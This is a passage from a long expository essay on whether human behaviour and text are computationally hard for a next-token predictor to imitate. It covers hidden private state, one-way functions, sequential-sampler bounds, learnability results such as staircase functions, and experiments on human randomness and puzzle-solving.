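The theorem's window can also be hard to use in practice. The simplest method counts how often each symbol has followed each possible window, and there are 2⁹⁰⁰ windows of 900 binary symbols. Sharan and colleagues show that in general neither the window nor the amount of data can be much smaller. Their argument about data applies to efficient learners and large alphabets, and it depends on the assumption that certain random constraint puzzles are hard, as does the security of Blocki's image map. The theorem's guarantee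 is also weak when the past and future share a lot of information, as the two halves of a long novel do.

### Committing first and revealing later

In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, to establish that he had found it first without revealing it. Two years later he gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). Hooke only had to put 14 letters in alphabetical order to make the anagram, but a reader had to find the right one of 1.2 billion arrangements to solve it.

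That is a secret of about 30 bits, and a modern computer could try every arrangement. Arithmetic makes the gap between writer and reader much wider. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pointed out in 2023 that the internet probably contains lists that give the product of two primes before the primes, and others that give a hash before the text it was computed from. A language model trained on these lists has to predict the primes from their product and the text from its hash.

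A person who starts with 43 and 47 does one multiplication and writes "2021 = 43 × 47". A predictor that is given only "2021 =" has to find a factor, which takes a few trial divisions. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but in 2020 a team used about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a number less than half as long as their product.

The predictor can calculate many of the primes' digits from earlier ones. Once it has the first prime, it can find the second by division. Don Coppersmith also showed in 1996 that the product and the leading half of one prime's digits are enough to calculate the other half quickly. A good enough predictor would therefore do badly on only the first 150 digits or so, for a total loss of about 500 bits. A predictor with unlimited computation could predict all the digits.

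With a hash, much of the loss comes before the secret appears. Suppose somebody writes the 256-bit hash of a sentence and then the sentence itself, and that the sentence has 128 bits of entropy. The hash adds none, because the sentence determines it, so an unlimited predictor loses only 128 bits on the pair. A feasible one presumably has to treat the hash as random, which costs 256 bits, and then predict the sentence as if it had never seen the hash, which costs another 128. Its excess loss is 256 bits. (This doesn't happen if the secret is one word from a dictionary, because the predictor can hash the whole dictionary.)

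The writer has the same advantage as in Fortnow's example of f(x) followed by x. He chooses the primes or the sentence first, then computes the value that appears before them on the page. He never has to invert the function, but a predictor that reads from left to right does.

### What Yudkowsky's examples establish

Yudkowsky argued that a system trained to predict human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it. Someone making up a list of primes can choose any he likes, but a predictor has to give a high probability to the ones he chose, which can take far more ability.

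Some of his examples don't involve computational hardness, and even a predictor with unlimited computing power would lose bits on them. One is the results section of a scientific paper, which a predictor would have to know before reading it. The outcome of an experiment may depend on information that no amount of thought could supply. Another is a string of nonsense words that somebody has just made up. The choice of words may be partly random, or depend on things in the speaker's head that leave no trace anywhere else.

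One critic replied that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its loss function rewards. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but that doesn't make them able to do it. A system with limited computation has to use it where it reduces the loss most, and would waste it by using much on strings that take a great deal of computation to work out. The critic also thought that comparing the difficulty of predicting text with the difficulty of being a person made no sense without specifying how well each has to be done.

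Another reply describes a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking RSA, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a system trained on the game will win a third of the time, an unimpressive result that it would also get without the encrypted message.

Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the supposed ceiling, and agreed that predicting text isn't harder in principle than the problems humans evolved to solve. His examples do refute the ceiling, since the training objective still rewards improvement beyond the writer's level. His critics explain why training may still produce no improvement on these particular strings. Nobody in the exchange claims that a feasible predictor could learn to factor large products or invert good hashes. His critics therefore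 accept that some human text is computationally hard to predict, but disagree with him about what this implies for the abilities of trained systems.

### The price of removing private state

Private state can range in size from the novelist's choice of murderer to a 300-digit prime. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) work out how much a text generator loses without it. They study *sequential samplers*, which produce a text one symbol at a time. At each step, the sampler can do any efficient computation on the text so far, draw fresh random numbers, and pass k bits of private state to the next step. A sampler with k = 0 is *stateless*. A language model that keeps no hidden notes is stateless because everything it carries between steps is a function of the visible text.

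They prove that a stateless sampler can closely approximate any sampler with k bits of state, at a cost that grows roughly as 2ᵏ. To choose the next symbol, it needs to know which private states are likely given the text so far. It finds out by trial:

1. It runs the original sampler's first step many times and keeps the private states from the runs that produced the text's actual first symbol.
2. It draws from these states to start many runs of the second step, again keeps the states from the runs that match the text, and continues in this way to the end of the text.
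3. It draws one of the remaining states and uses it to produce the next symbol.

It also gives every possible state a little extra weight, so that bad luck in the draws never rules out the true one.

For a text of 100 binary symbols and a total error of at most one bit, their construction uses 80,000 × 2ᵏ runs for each earlier position in the text. The number of bits in the secret makes an enormous difference:

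| Private state | Possible states | Runs for each earlier position | Runs to produce the last symbol | Time at 10¹¹ runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 16 | 1.3 million | 127 million | about a thousandth of a second |
| k = 40 | 1.1 trillion | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | nearly three years |

A crime novelist who picks the murderer from 16 suspects has four bits of private state. An imitator that isn't told the choice can still imitate the novelist by tracking all 16 possibilities and giving each the right weight at every point in the story. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possibilities, which makes this method impractical. In general, k bits give 2^k possibilities, so if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, the computation is polynomial in that length and private state gives the writer no important advantage.

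It is less clear that so much work is necessary. Arnon and colleagues prove that estimating an unknown distribution over 2ᵏ states from samples alone, with an expected error of at most a quarter of a bit, takes at least 3/8 × 2ᵏ samples in the worst case. That is 6 samples for k = 4 and 412 billion for k = 40. The proof groups the states into pairs, and a hidden coin flip for each pair decides which of its two states is possible, so each sample settles only one pair. But a stateless sampler might have a better way to find the likely states than sampling, and Arnon and colleagues say that their bound doesn't rule this out. For the man with 40 independent opinions, keeping a separate tally for each opinion avoids this work altogether.

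Pseudorandom generators are the best evidence that some cases have no such shortcut. A sampler with private state can store the generator's k-bit seed and compute the output bit by bit. Without private state, a sampler seems to have to search all 2ᵏ seeds for the one that fits the text so far.

### Measuring what remains out of reach

*Next-block pseudoentropy* measures how unpredictable a text looks to an observer with limited computing power. The apparent uncertainty at each position is the highest entropy that a random replacement for the next symbol could have without an efficient test, given the text so far, detecting the exchange. The pseudoentropy of the text is the sum of these values over all positions.

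Pseudoentropy is always at least as high as the true entropy, and the gap between them is, up to small errors, the lowest total excess loss that any efficient stateless sampler can achieve. Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng proved the main result behind this in 2012, and Arnon and colleagues give a precise version for text written one symbol at a time. The gap is close to zero for the novelist's four bits, but for a long pseudorandom text generated from a short seed it is nearly the whole length of the text.

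They also consider the general form of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a random n-bit string x comes after f(x) for a one-way function f. They prove that every efficient, stateless, left-to-right sampler has a total error of more than log₂ n bits on such pairs. If a sampler's total error were at most log₂ n bits, then given f(x) as the start of a text, it would continue with an input that f maps to f(x) at least one time in n, and f would not be one-way.

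For n = 128, log₂ n is only 7 bits, which is small for a 256-bit string. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a much larger loss for a similar text of 2n pseudorandom bits followed by the n-bit seed that produced them. If one-way functions exist, any efficient next-token model has a total excess loss of at least (1 − ε)n bits on this text, for any fixed ε > 0 and all large enough n. This loss therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

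With n = 128, the text has 384 bits but only 128 bits of entropy. The theorem applies to large n, so it is only a rough guide at this size, but it suggests an excess loss of at least about 128 bits, or a third of a bit per bit of text. The bound includes only the loss on the pseudorandom part, so any difficulty in predicting the seed would add to the loss.

A compression program avoids this problem because it can read the whole text, throw away the first 256 bits and keep only the seed, from which it can recompute those bits. Mazor and colleagues use this to separate compression in general from next-token prediction. They show that next-token prediction is equivalent, within two bits, to compression that preserves alphabetical order. Reversing the text also removes the problem, because a predictor that sees the seed first loses 128 bits on it and can then compute everything that follows.

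### A limit on writing in order

These are limits on generating or predicting text in a fixed order, not on learning. In both papers, they hold even if whoever builds the model knows the target distribution completely. A model could imitate the clerk if it had his key. But if a writer picks new primes for every text, there is no key to store, and a perfect description of how he works would not help a model factor the next product.

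The parity model is at the other extreme. Someone who knows the secret string can calculate each result from the visible bits, apart from the noise, without any private state, so all the difficulty is in learning the string. But if every document came from a new person with a new string, even a perfectly trained model would have to work out the string from each document, and the difficulty would move from training to prediction.

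People often write out of order, drafting the end before the beginning or going back to add a sentence in the middle. Arnon and colleagues show that this matters by studying samplers that have no private state but can insert a symbol anywhere in the text. Such a sampler can write two primes and then insert their product in front of them. In the same way, it can produce any text of the form f(x) followed by x.

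A sampler that can insert bits into text it has already written can produce the output of certain pseudorandom generators, which no efficient stateless sampler can do if it writes in a fixed order. It first writes random bits, computes a seed from them, and appends the generator's output for that seed. It then inserts more random bits among the first ones. Nobody can tell which bits were there at the start, so the finished text no longer reveals the seed. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, other texts are too hard even for these samplers.

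A model with hidden notes also has private state. It can choose two primes, note them down and print their product before the primes themselves, but its notes won't help it predict primes that someone else chose. So the impossibility results limit generation only for models that write from left to right and remember nothing but the text. They apply more widely to prediction, because a predictor scored on a human record has to predict the symbols in the order they appear.

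### Secrets that people can't report

All these writers know their secrets and could tell the imitator. People also have knowledge that they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Bojinov and colleagues used this kind of memory to store a password that its holder couldn't reveal even under threat (*Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, a later version of a 2012 conference paper).

They trained people with a computer game in which circles fall down six columns, and the player has to press the right key as each one reaches the bottom. Most of the circles follow a secret, repeating sequence of 30 keys. The sequence contains each ordered pair of different keys exactly once, so it can't be worked out from how often keys or pairs occur. About 248 billion sequences satisfy this condition, so the secret contains about 38 bits of information. Training takes 3,780 circles and 30 to 45 minutes,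 and the game speeds up as players improve, to keep them at about 70% correct.

The login test lasts five or six minutes. It mixes the secret sequence with two unfamiliar ones and compares the player's accuracy on each. In the first experiment, 35 people averaged 79.2% on their trained sequence and 70.6% on the others. The difference was statistically detectable in 25 of the 35. After a week, it was detectable in 15 of 32 people. After two weeks, a test twice as long detected it in 49 of a separate group of 80. These detection rates are too low for a working login system, but they show that many people retained the secret.

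Participants could not have recited their own sequence. When they rated how familiar several sequences looked on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave their own an average of 6.5 and the others 5.15. The difference was small but reliable, so their knowledge wasn't wholly unconscious. However, people who recognised their sequence better did not perform it noticeably better.

An attacker can't ask for the secret, but he can make the holder play the game and watch for sequences the holder plays unusually well. Trying every sequence for five minutes each would take more than two million years. Bojinov and colleagues tested a shortcut by having 34 trained people play all 150 possible runs of three keys, ten times each, to see whether they played the 30 runs from the secret sequence better. Accuracy was 73.9% on those 30 runs and 73.2% on the rest, which is not a reliable difference.

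This protects the secret by making data slow to collect, since a person can play only so fast, but it doesn't make the secret computationally hard to learn. In further experiments, people did perform better on fragments of four or five keys from their sequence. There are only 750 possible runs of four keys, and a computer with enough recorded play could instantly compare a player's accuracy on all of them. Ordinary login sessions reveal even more, because the game shows the secret sequence on the screen each time. Bojinov and colleagues acknowledge that an eavesdropper who obtained several sessions could reconstruct the sequence.

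To behave in a way that is hard to learn from examples, a person would need implicit knowledge of a rule for answering new challenges correctly, just as someone who has consciously memorised the image map can use it to answer them. Bojinov and colleagues describe designing such a system as an open problem. They propose first testing whether people can implicitly learn structures more complex than a fixed sequence, such as Markov models.

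## The case that natural behaviour is easy on average

The ciphers, image maps and lists of primes in the last two sections are special cases that few people produce. But van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable in general, and so an imitator would fail on ordinary behaviour too.

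### A theorem about all behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free samples from the true distribution of situations and human behaviours. She has to find a program of limited length that responds to each situation with something a person might do. Her program only has to beat random choice by a non-negligible margin, and she only has to find it with non-negligible probability. They nevertheless present a proof that no polynomial-time method can succeed. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that gets exponentially many situations wrong.

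The proof starts from a problem about strings of n bits, each with a one-bit label. We are guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable. A method that solved Dr. Ingenia's problem could apparently do it. We would use the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh samples. If that program beats chance, the first case is true.

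Guerzhoy objects to the step that applies the method to the strings. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, so it might not work on other sources. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, for example), which rules out many distributions in advance. The proof works if the method must succeed on every distribution that a fast program can sample, but then it proves a theorem about learning in general, like those of Kearns and Valiant, rather than one about people.

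The proof doesn't depend on the data coming from people, so Guerzhoy can substitute other data. With ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same argument would prove that learning to classify the images is intractable, although a neural network did so successfully in 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet's pictures have a fixed size, while intractability concerns how difficulty grows as inputs get larger. That objection doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, in which a learner has to say whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for images of any size, yet the argument would prove it intractable as well.

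A program that answers every question with "I don't know" would easily meet the theorem's low standard of beating random choice, without having learned anything, because people give that answer to a fair share of questions and almost never say a random string of letters. The distributions in the proof, on which no feasible learner beats chance at all, are therefore very unlike human conversation, though this doesn't make people easy to imitate well.

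Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, and later work from the same group repeats the conclusion without addressing the objection. The closest they come to an answer is their earlier point that the distribution in the proof isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy responds that this excludes too little, because a fast program can also produce ungrammatical strings that nobody would write, or compute every "behaviour" with a cryptographic hash.

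### Looking for a hard part

A narrower theorem might still show that some identifiable part of human behaviour is hard to learn, such as the answers people give when they carry out algorithms. Guerzhoy doubts that this would save the proof. People have small working memories, so they do long calculations with pen and paper. Learning may be easier if the records include this written working, and removing it may make the problem unnatural, like predicting the output of a one-time pad without the pad. He also suggests that people may mostly carry out algorithms for which code already exists, in which case the learning problem would probably be tractable for an imitator with that code in its training data.

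The pad is a poor example here, because even an unlimited learner couldn't predict its output. The clerk with the 128-bit key is the harder case, and existing code doesn't help with him. An imitator may have read the public code for AES many times, but that code doesn't contain the clerk's key. Guerzhoy's point about code holds for algorithms with no secret part, which probably include most of the arithmetic, accounting and form-filling that people do.

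He does not claim the opposite of the theorem, and he acknowledges that nobody has shown that the structure of human behaviour makes it tractable to learn. A proof either way would need a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for a learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in preference for some rules over others. A learner whose bias happens to suit human behaviour may succeed even where a blind search through all possible rules is hopeless.

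Guerzhoy (2026) comes closer to a positive argument in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. He points out that a physical process on Earth has already produced organisms that use language. If producing them were computationally intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in such an event.

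The fact that evolution produced humans is a reasonable argument that language-using systems are possible to find, but it has much less to do with imitation. Evolution produced a creature that could talk by testing candidates against the world for an immense time. It never had to work out the rule behind a particular person's behaviour from a record of that behaviour, so it could produce a clerk who uses a cipher without having to break the cipher.

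### Hardness by accident

Another argument for easiness is that hard problems seldom arise unless somebody builds them. The cipher AES mixes the message and the key in ten rounds. An attacker can break a four-round version if he can have a few hundred messages of his choice encrypted. Similarly, logical satisfiability is NP-complete, but engineers who check chip designs routinely use solvers on formulas with a million variables. These formulas describe something with parts, and the solvers can exploit that. A random formula with only several hundred variables can be too hard for the same solvers if it has three variables in each clause and about 4.27 clauses for each variable.

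Ordinary behaviour might be easy to learn for the same reason, if it has no random key and no thorough mixing. But a rule can be hard to learn without ingenious design. Parity with noise is hard because no part of the secret string gives a signal on its own, so a learner who has found all but one of the marked places predicts no better than one who has found none. Whether a learner can make progress by finding one part of a rule at a time therefore matters more than whether anybody designed the rule.

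### Rules with a first step

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues study this in a series of papers on *staircase functions*, which they began in 2021. Write each yes-or-no fact as +1 or −1, so that the parity of several facts is their product. With x₁ for the first relevant fact, x₂ for the second and so on, a staircase function with ten steps is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃ ⋯ x₁₀.

A hypothetical official knows 100 independent facts about each applicant, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and scores the applicant by this formula. The learner doesn't know which ten facts affect the score. It can first multiply the score by each fact in turn and average the results over past applicants. The average is close to 1 for x₁ and close to 0 for the other 99 facts, so the learner can identify x₁. It then tests the product of x₁ with each of the other 99 facts in the same way, which identifies x₂. Finding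 all ten facts takes 955 tests, and records of about 1,000 applicants make the averages accurate enough.

Now suppose the official uses only the last term, x₁x₂x₃ ⋯ x₁₀. The average is then 0 for every single fact, every pair and every other product that isn't exactly the right one. A learner that works by correlation has to look among all 17 trillion sets of ten facts. The staircase score contains this very same product, but its earlier terms lead the learner to it. (Algebra can also find the product, at least if there isn't much noise. Neural networks in ordinary training rely mainly on correlations, so the comparison is most relevant to them.)

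Abbe and colleagues proved that a neural network trained one layer at a time can learn functions with this kind of structure in polynomial time. In 2023 they introduced the *leap*, the largest number of new facts a learner has to discover at once when it learns the terms in the best order. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the ten-fact parity a leap of 10. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, because after x₁ the learner has to find x₂ and x₃ together. For functions that depend on only a few of n facts, they conjectured that training time grows roughly as n to the power of the leap, or as n² if the leap is 1. They proved a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks. With 100 facts, the conjecture gives roughly 10,000 units of time for a leap of 1 or 2, a million for a leap of 3, and 10²⁰ for a leap of 10.

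The theory explains how a complicated rule can be easy to learn, but nobody has measured the leap of human behaviour. Most behaviour plausibly has a low leap. For example, a doctor's decision depends on how several symptoms combine, but most of the symptoms also make a diagnosis more or less likely on their own. Blocki and colleagues, by contrast, had to design their image map so that no single image or pair of images revealed any information.

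Real facts are also less evenly split than the theory assumes, which can help a learner with small leaps but does little for large ones. If each fact is +1 for three applicants in four, the product of three facts has a covariance of 0.19 with each of them, which a learner would soon notice. With evenly split facts, the covariance would be zero. For a product of ten uneven facts, it is only 0.0015, and detecting it would take several million cases.

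### Languages that had to be learned

The way languages and customs are passed on might keep their leaps small. A word or a rule of grammar survives only if new speakers pick it up, and each of them hears only a small fraction of the sentences possible in the language. When learners can't work out a form from a few examples, they replace it with a guess. After many generations, the forms that remain should be learnable from a few examples.

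Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith tested this in 2008 with an artificial language for naming 27 moving pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. The first names were random strings of syllables. Each participant studied about half of the pictures with their names, then named all 27, including those they had never seen. The next participant studied about half of these answers and did the same. The experimenters ran four such chains of ten people.

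The languages became much easier to learn, but mostly by losing distinctions. One chain ended with only five words, and a single word covered everything that moved horizontally. In a second experiment with four more chains, the experimenters prevented this. If a participant gave several pictures the same name, they passed only one of those pictures, with its name, to the next person. This time names made of parts developed, though none of the participants had set out to design such a system. In one chain, names began with *n*, *l* or *r* for black, blue or red and ended with *ki*, *plo* or *pilu* for the three motions, with a less regular part for the shape in between.

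Names with parts survive because people can learn them from a partial sample. A random language has 27 unrelated names, and someone who studies 14 of them can only guess at the other 13. A regular language builds its 27 names from nine pieces, three each for colour, shape and motion. Each piece appears in four or five of the 14 names on average, so the learner has several chances to notice it and can then construct the names he hasn't seen.

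The experiment shows that transmission through a narrow channel can create the kind of structure that staircase learners need. It doesn't show hard rules disappearing, because no language with only 27 names could be computationally hard. Whatever people learn from examples alone can't be hard in principle, because the human brain learns it in a feasible amount of time. That is true even if engineers don't know how to build another learner with the same inductive bias.

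The argument covers only behaviour that people have passed on to one another many times, such as grammar, greetings, table manners and most of the plots of popular stories. It doesn't cover a secret that one person makes up and uses the next day.

### Attempts to measure the structure

Recent work tries to measure learnable structure in behaviour directly, beginning with language models. One can arrange a model's predictions in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation and next symbol. Each entry is the *logit*, here the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that symbol after that beginning and continuation. The table's *rank* is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others by adding and scaling. In 2025 Golowich, Liu and Shetty reported that tables from a range of modern language models are close to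 low rank. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated prompts.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives a learning algorithm for models with this property. The learner can submit any opening sequence of symbols and receive the log-probability of every possible next symbol, to within a small error. The algorithm produces an imitation that is fast to sample from and close to the original in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to the same event.

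Low rank isn't enough to make human text easy to learn. The official in the last section gives a verdict that depends on the parity of certain facts out of 128. Suppose the record lists the facts one by one and then the verdict. A beginning of any given length then affects the rest only through whether the count of relevant facts so far is even or odd, so the table for that length has only two different rows and its rank is at most 2. Yet nobody knows a feasible way to learn from his records which facts the verdict depends on.

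The difference comes from the queries. A learner that can query probabilities submits an applicant for whom only the first fact is true, then one for whom only the second is true, and so on. After 128 queries it has identified which facts count, because only those reverse the odds. An imitator that has only records can't choose the applicants, and people don't report log-probabilities.

Another problem with using trained models as evidence about people is that their low rank reflects only what they learned. A feasible imitator treats pseudorandom text as noise, which adds nothing to the rank. So if human text contained structure that no feasible learner could extract, the rank of models trained on it would not reflect that structure.

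Finzi and colleagues try to measure the structure in the data itself, for an observer with limited computing time. For every program that can predict the data within the time limit, they add the program's length to its prediction loss on the data, both in bits. The program with the smallest total is the best description. Its length is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that this observer can extract, and its loss is the *time-bounded entropy*.

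Suppose one program for a text of a million characters is 5,000 bits long and encodes the text at 2 bits per character, for a total of 2,005,000 bits. A second program is 400,000 bits long but encodes the text at 1.5 bits per character, for a total of 1,900,000. If no other program within the time limit has a smaller total, the epiplexity is 400,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 1,500,000. The output of a pseudorandom generator, which a feasible model can predict no better than coin flips, has an epiplexity close to zero.

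A high epiplexity would therefore be good evidence that a body of text contains a lot of learnable structure. But it would not show how much structure remains unlearned, because hidden rules and true randomness both count as time-bounded entropy. Raising the time limit might expose some hidden rules by lowering the loss, but with a good cipher the loss would stay flat until the observer had time to search the keys, and nobody could run the test that long.

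The exact quantity also can't be computed in practice, because nobody can search through all those programs. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses a substitute by Zhang and Levin that replaces the search with a calculation on a spectrum. Among spectra with the same total, the substitute favours those that are spread more evenly. Such a score may be useful for training, but it partly reflects the choice of substitute, so it would be weak evidence about how much structure people's behaviour contains.

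### The pupil and the onlooker

Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has to discover the structure behind them. If the learner also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply, because there is hardly any structure left to discover.

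Pupils are often told how to do a task, which an onlooker has to work out without that help. A teacher explains long division step by step, and the clerk can read out the 39 decimal digits of his key to a successor in half a minute. This difference is the main objection to inferring that behaviour is easy to learn because people learn it. That people learn a job quickly doesn't show that an imitator could learn it from records of the job being done.

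The objection does little to weaken the evidence from the iterated-learning experiments, because the participants were onlookers too. They saw only pictures and names, and nobody explained anything to them. Children also learn most of their first language without anyone stating its grammar. However, they hear words along with the things the words refer to, and they can ask questions, while an imitator trained on text has only the words.

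The strength of the objection about explicit teaching depends a good deal on whether the records include the lesson. Textbooks explain long division, and manuals explain how to fill in tax forms, so an imitator that reads them gets the instruction as well as examples of the behaviour. This supports Guerzhoy's argument about existing code, and it probably applies to most rules that a society teaches to everyone. The objection is strongest for rules that one person tells another in private.

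Even a secret code can be easy to work out. Some antique dealers write what they paid for an item on its tag in letters, each standing for a digit according to a ten-letter word that the owner tells new assistants. A customer doesn't know the word, but there are only 3.6 million ways to match ten letters with ten digits. The first letter also tends to go with how expensive the item is, so an imitator with a few hundred tags and selling prices could work out the code without trying every match.

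The old calculation of Easter was more elaborate. Until 1582 the western Church combined a 19-year cycle for the moon with a 28-year cycle for the days of the week, so the sequence of dates repeated only after 532 years. Clergy learned the method from tables and verses, but an onlooker could have worked it out from a list of past dates covering fewer than 532 years. The tables put the Easter full moon on the same date every 19 years, and Easter was the Sunday after it. The dates of Easters 19 years apart therefore never differed by more than six days, although the feast could fall on any of 35 dates. An onlooker could find the 19-year cycle from this pattern, and the 28-year cycle is simple to find from there.

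Both rules are easy for an onlooker to learn because their parts leave separate traces. They are only two examples, and other rules might show that ordinary behaviour is hard to learn. Such a rule would have to be common in daily life, pass from person to person without getting into the records, and have parts that give no signal until a learner has found nearly all of them. A cipher key meets the last two conditions, but it is much harder to think of a rule that meets all three and that people follow without a machine.

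## The case from the limits of human cognition

Such rules may be hard to think of because people can't calculate much in their heads. A person holds only a few items in mind at once, follows one line of thought at a time and soon tires of exact arithmetic. The argument is that if unaided behaviour involves so little computation, it must be simple, and an imitator with far more computing power should be able to learn it.

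Good evidence shows that people are limited in these ways. The inference that these limits make human behaviour learnable is weaker, because some rules that a person can follow in a few seconds are very hard to learn from examples.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people process about 10 bits of information a second, almost whatever they are doing. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, and English has about one bit of entropy per character, so she produces about 10 bits a second. She slows down sharply if she copies random letters. Small differences in how hard she hits the keys don't count toward the rate, because they don't affect the task.

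Other activities give similar figures. A lecturer speaks at about 13 bits a second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft acts at about 10. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for 5.5 seconds and takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. The full list runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. But the light receptors of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to serial thought. The senses process a million signals in parallel, while even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

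The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

The more important problem for an imitator is that the rate measures the choices a person makes, not the computation behind them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the speed at which a person can settle uncertainty about the outcome of a task. Blocki answered image-map challenges at one digit every 7.5 seconds, or 0.44 bits a second. That is less than a twentieth of the supposed limit, yet his answers are plausibly hard to learn from a short record.

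The estimate for typing cannot exclude hidden rules either. The figure of one bit per character goes back to Claude Shannon, who measured how well people guess the next letter of a text. If the text followed a rule that no guesser could spot, his method would count the rule's effects as information.

### Trying to be random

People are bad at being unpredictable, even when they need to be and would benefit from running a good pseudorandom generator in their heads. For *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), Abellán, Acín and colleagues recruited about 100,000 people to supply unpredictable choices for a set of physics experiments by typing 0s and 1s in an online game. A program tried to predict each choice from the player's earlier ones, and players scored better if it failed. Of the 97,347,490 choices, 52.4% were 0s, and players switched digits 64.1% of the time, whereas a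 fair coin would switch half the time.

A program that always predicts a switch would therefore be right on 64% of these choices. Programs that adapt to one person can do better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote one that guessed which of two keys his students would press next. He reports that about 70% accuracy is easy to reach, and that he couldn't beat the program himself. Similar programs, which look for short patterns in a player's past moves, have beaten people at repeated rock, paper, scissors (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*).

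These failures seem to be related to limited working memory. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* cites evidence that the task uses the part of working memory that directs attention, and that people with frontal lobe damage do worse at it. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, suggest a different cause. They think people produce each item by moving a short way from the last one, using the same method the mind uses to estimate probabilities. In two experiments, people showed the same flaws when they drew from distributions that were uneven or that they had only just learned.

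But the habits reduce a predictor's loss only slightly. Forecasting a 64% chance of a switch gives a loss of 0.94 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for blind guessing. A program that is right 70% of the time, and equally confident in every guess, still has a loss of 0.88 bits. According to *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, people's sequences hardly differ from a fair coin's under some methods of comparison.

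In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found a way to measure how much a predictor could improve. They used 21,975 strings of eight coin flips made up by 167 people, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Seven flips have only 128 possible sequences, so a table can record how often people continued each sequence with heads. With about 170 strings for each entry, the table comes close to the best possible prediction from seven flips.

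The best psychological model tested achieved only 24% of the table's improvement over guesswork. (A leading theory of how people value gambles achieved 95% on a similar test.) But the table has only 128 entries, so the behaviour was easy to learn even though the psychological model predicted it poorly. An earlier version of the work, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), also gives a small decision tree for predicting the eighth flip. If the seventh flip was heads, the tree gives heads a 48% chance. If the seventh was tails, the chance is 37% when the first four were all heads and 54% otherwise.

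The table stands in for an unlimited learner, but only over the last seven flips. If someone's choice depended on a flip thirty places back, the effect would look like noise in the table. The experiments therefore show that people have habits they can't suppress and that simple programs can learn them, but not whether the other nine-tenths of a bit comes from randomness, missing information or a hidden rule. The best evidence against a hidden rule is that people switch digits 64% of the time, which they probably wouldn't do if they could follow one.

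### Puzzles that defeat people

Limited computation also affects which problems people can solve. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) gave about two dozen people a satisfiability puzzle in the form of light bulbs. Participants had up to 110 seconds to decide whether they could set five variables so that every bulb lit up, and their average accuracy was 87%. A second group had 40 seconds to decide whether a route of a given length could visit all 20 cities on a map, and averaged 85%. In an earlier experiment, people had 25 seconds to decide whether some of six items would fit in a knapsack and reach a target value, and averaged 83%.

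Random puzzles of these kinds are hardest for computers when the constraints are neither loose nor tight, so that about half the puzzles have a solution, and people also did worse on those. A second measure of difficulty, for single puzzles, is the distance between the target and the best achievable result. A shopper can easily see that £5 won't cover a £50 basket, but has to add carefully if the basket costs £5.10. This measure explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between route puzzles, 47% for knapsacks and only 17% for light bulbs. Franco and colleagues think the light-bulb figure may be low because of the study's design, in which every light-bulb puzzle with a solution scored zero on the measure. In a later knapsack study, *Not so smart?*, participants solved 50.3% of the puzzles, and they did worse when they had to place more items correctly before a simple rule of thumb could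 complete the solution.

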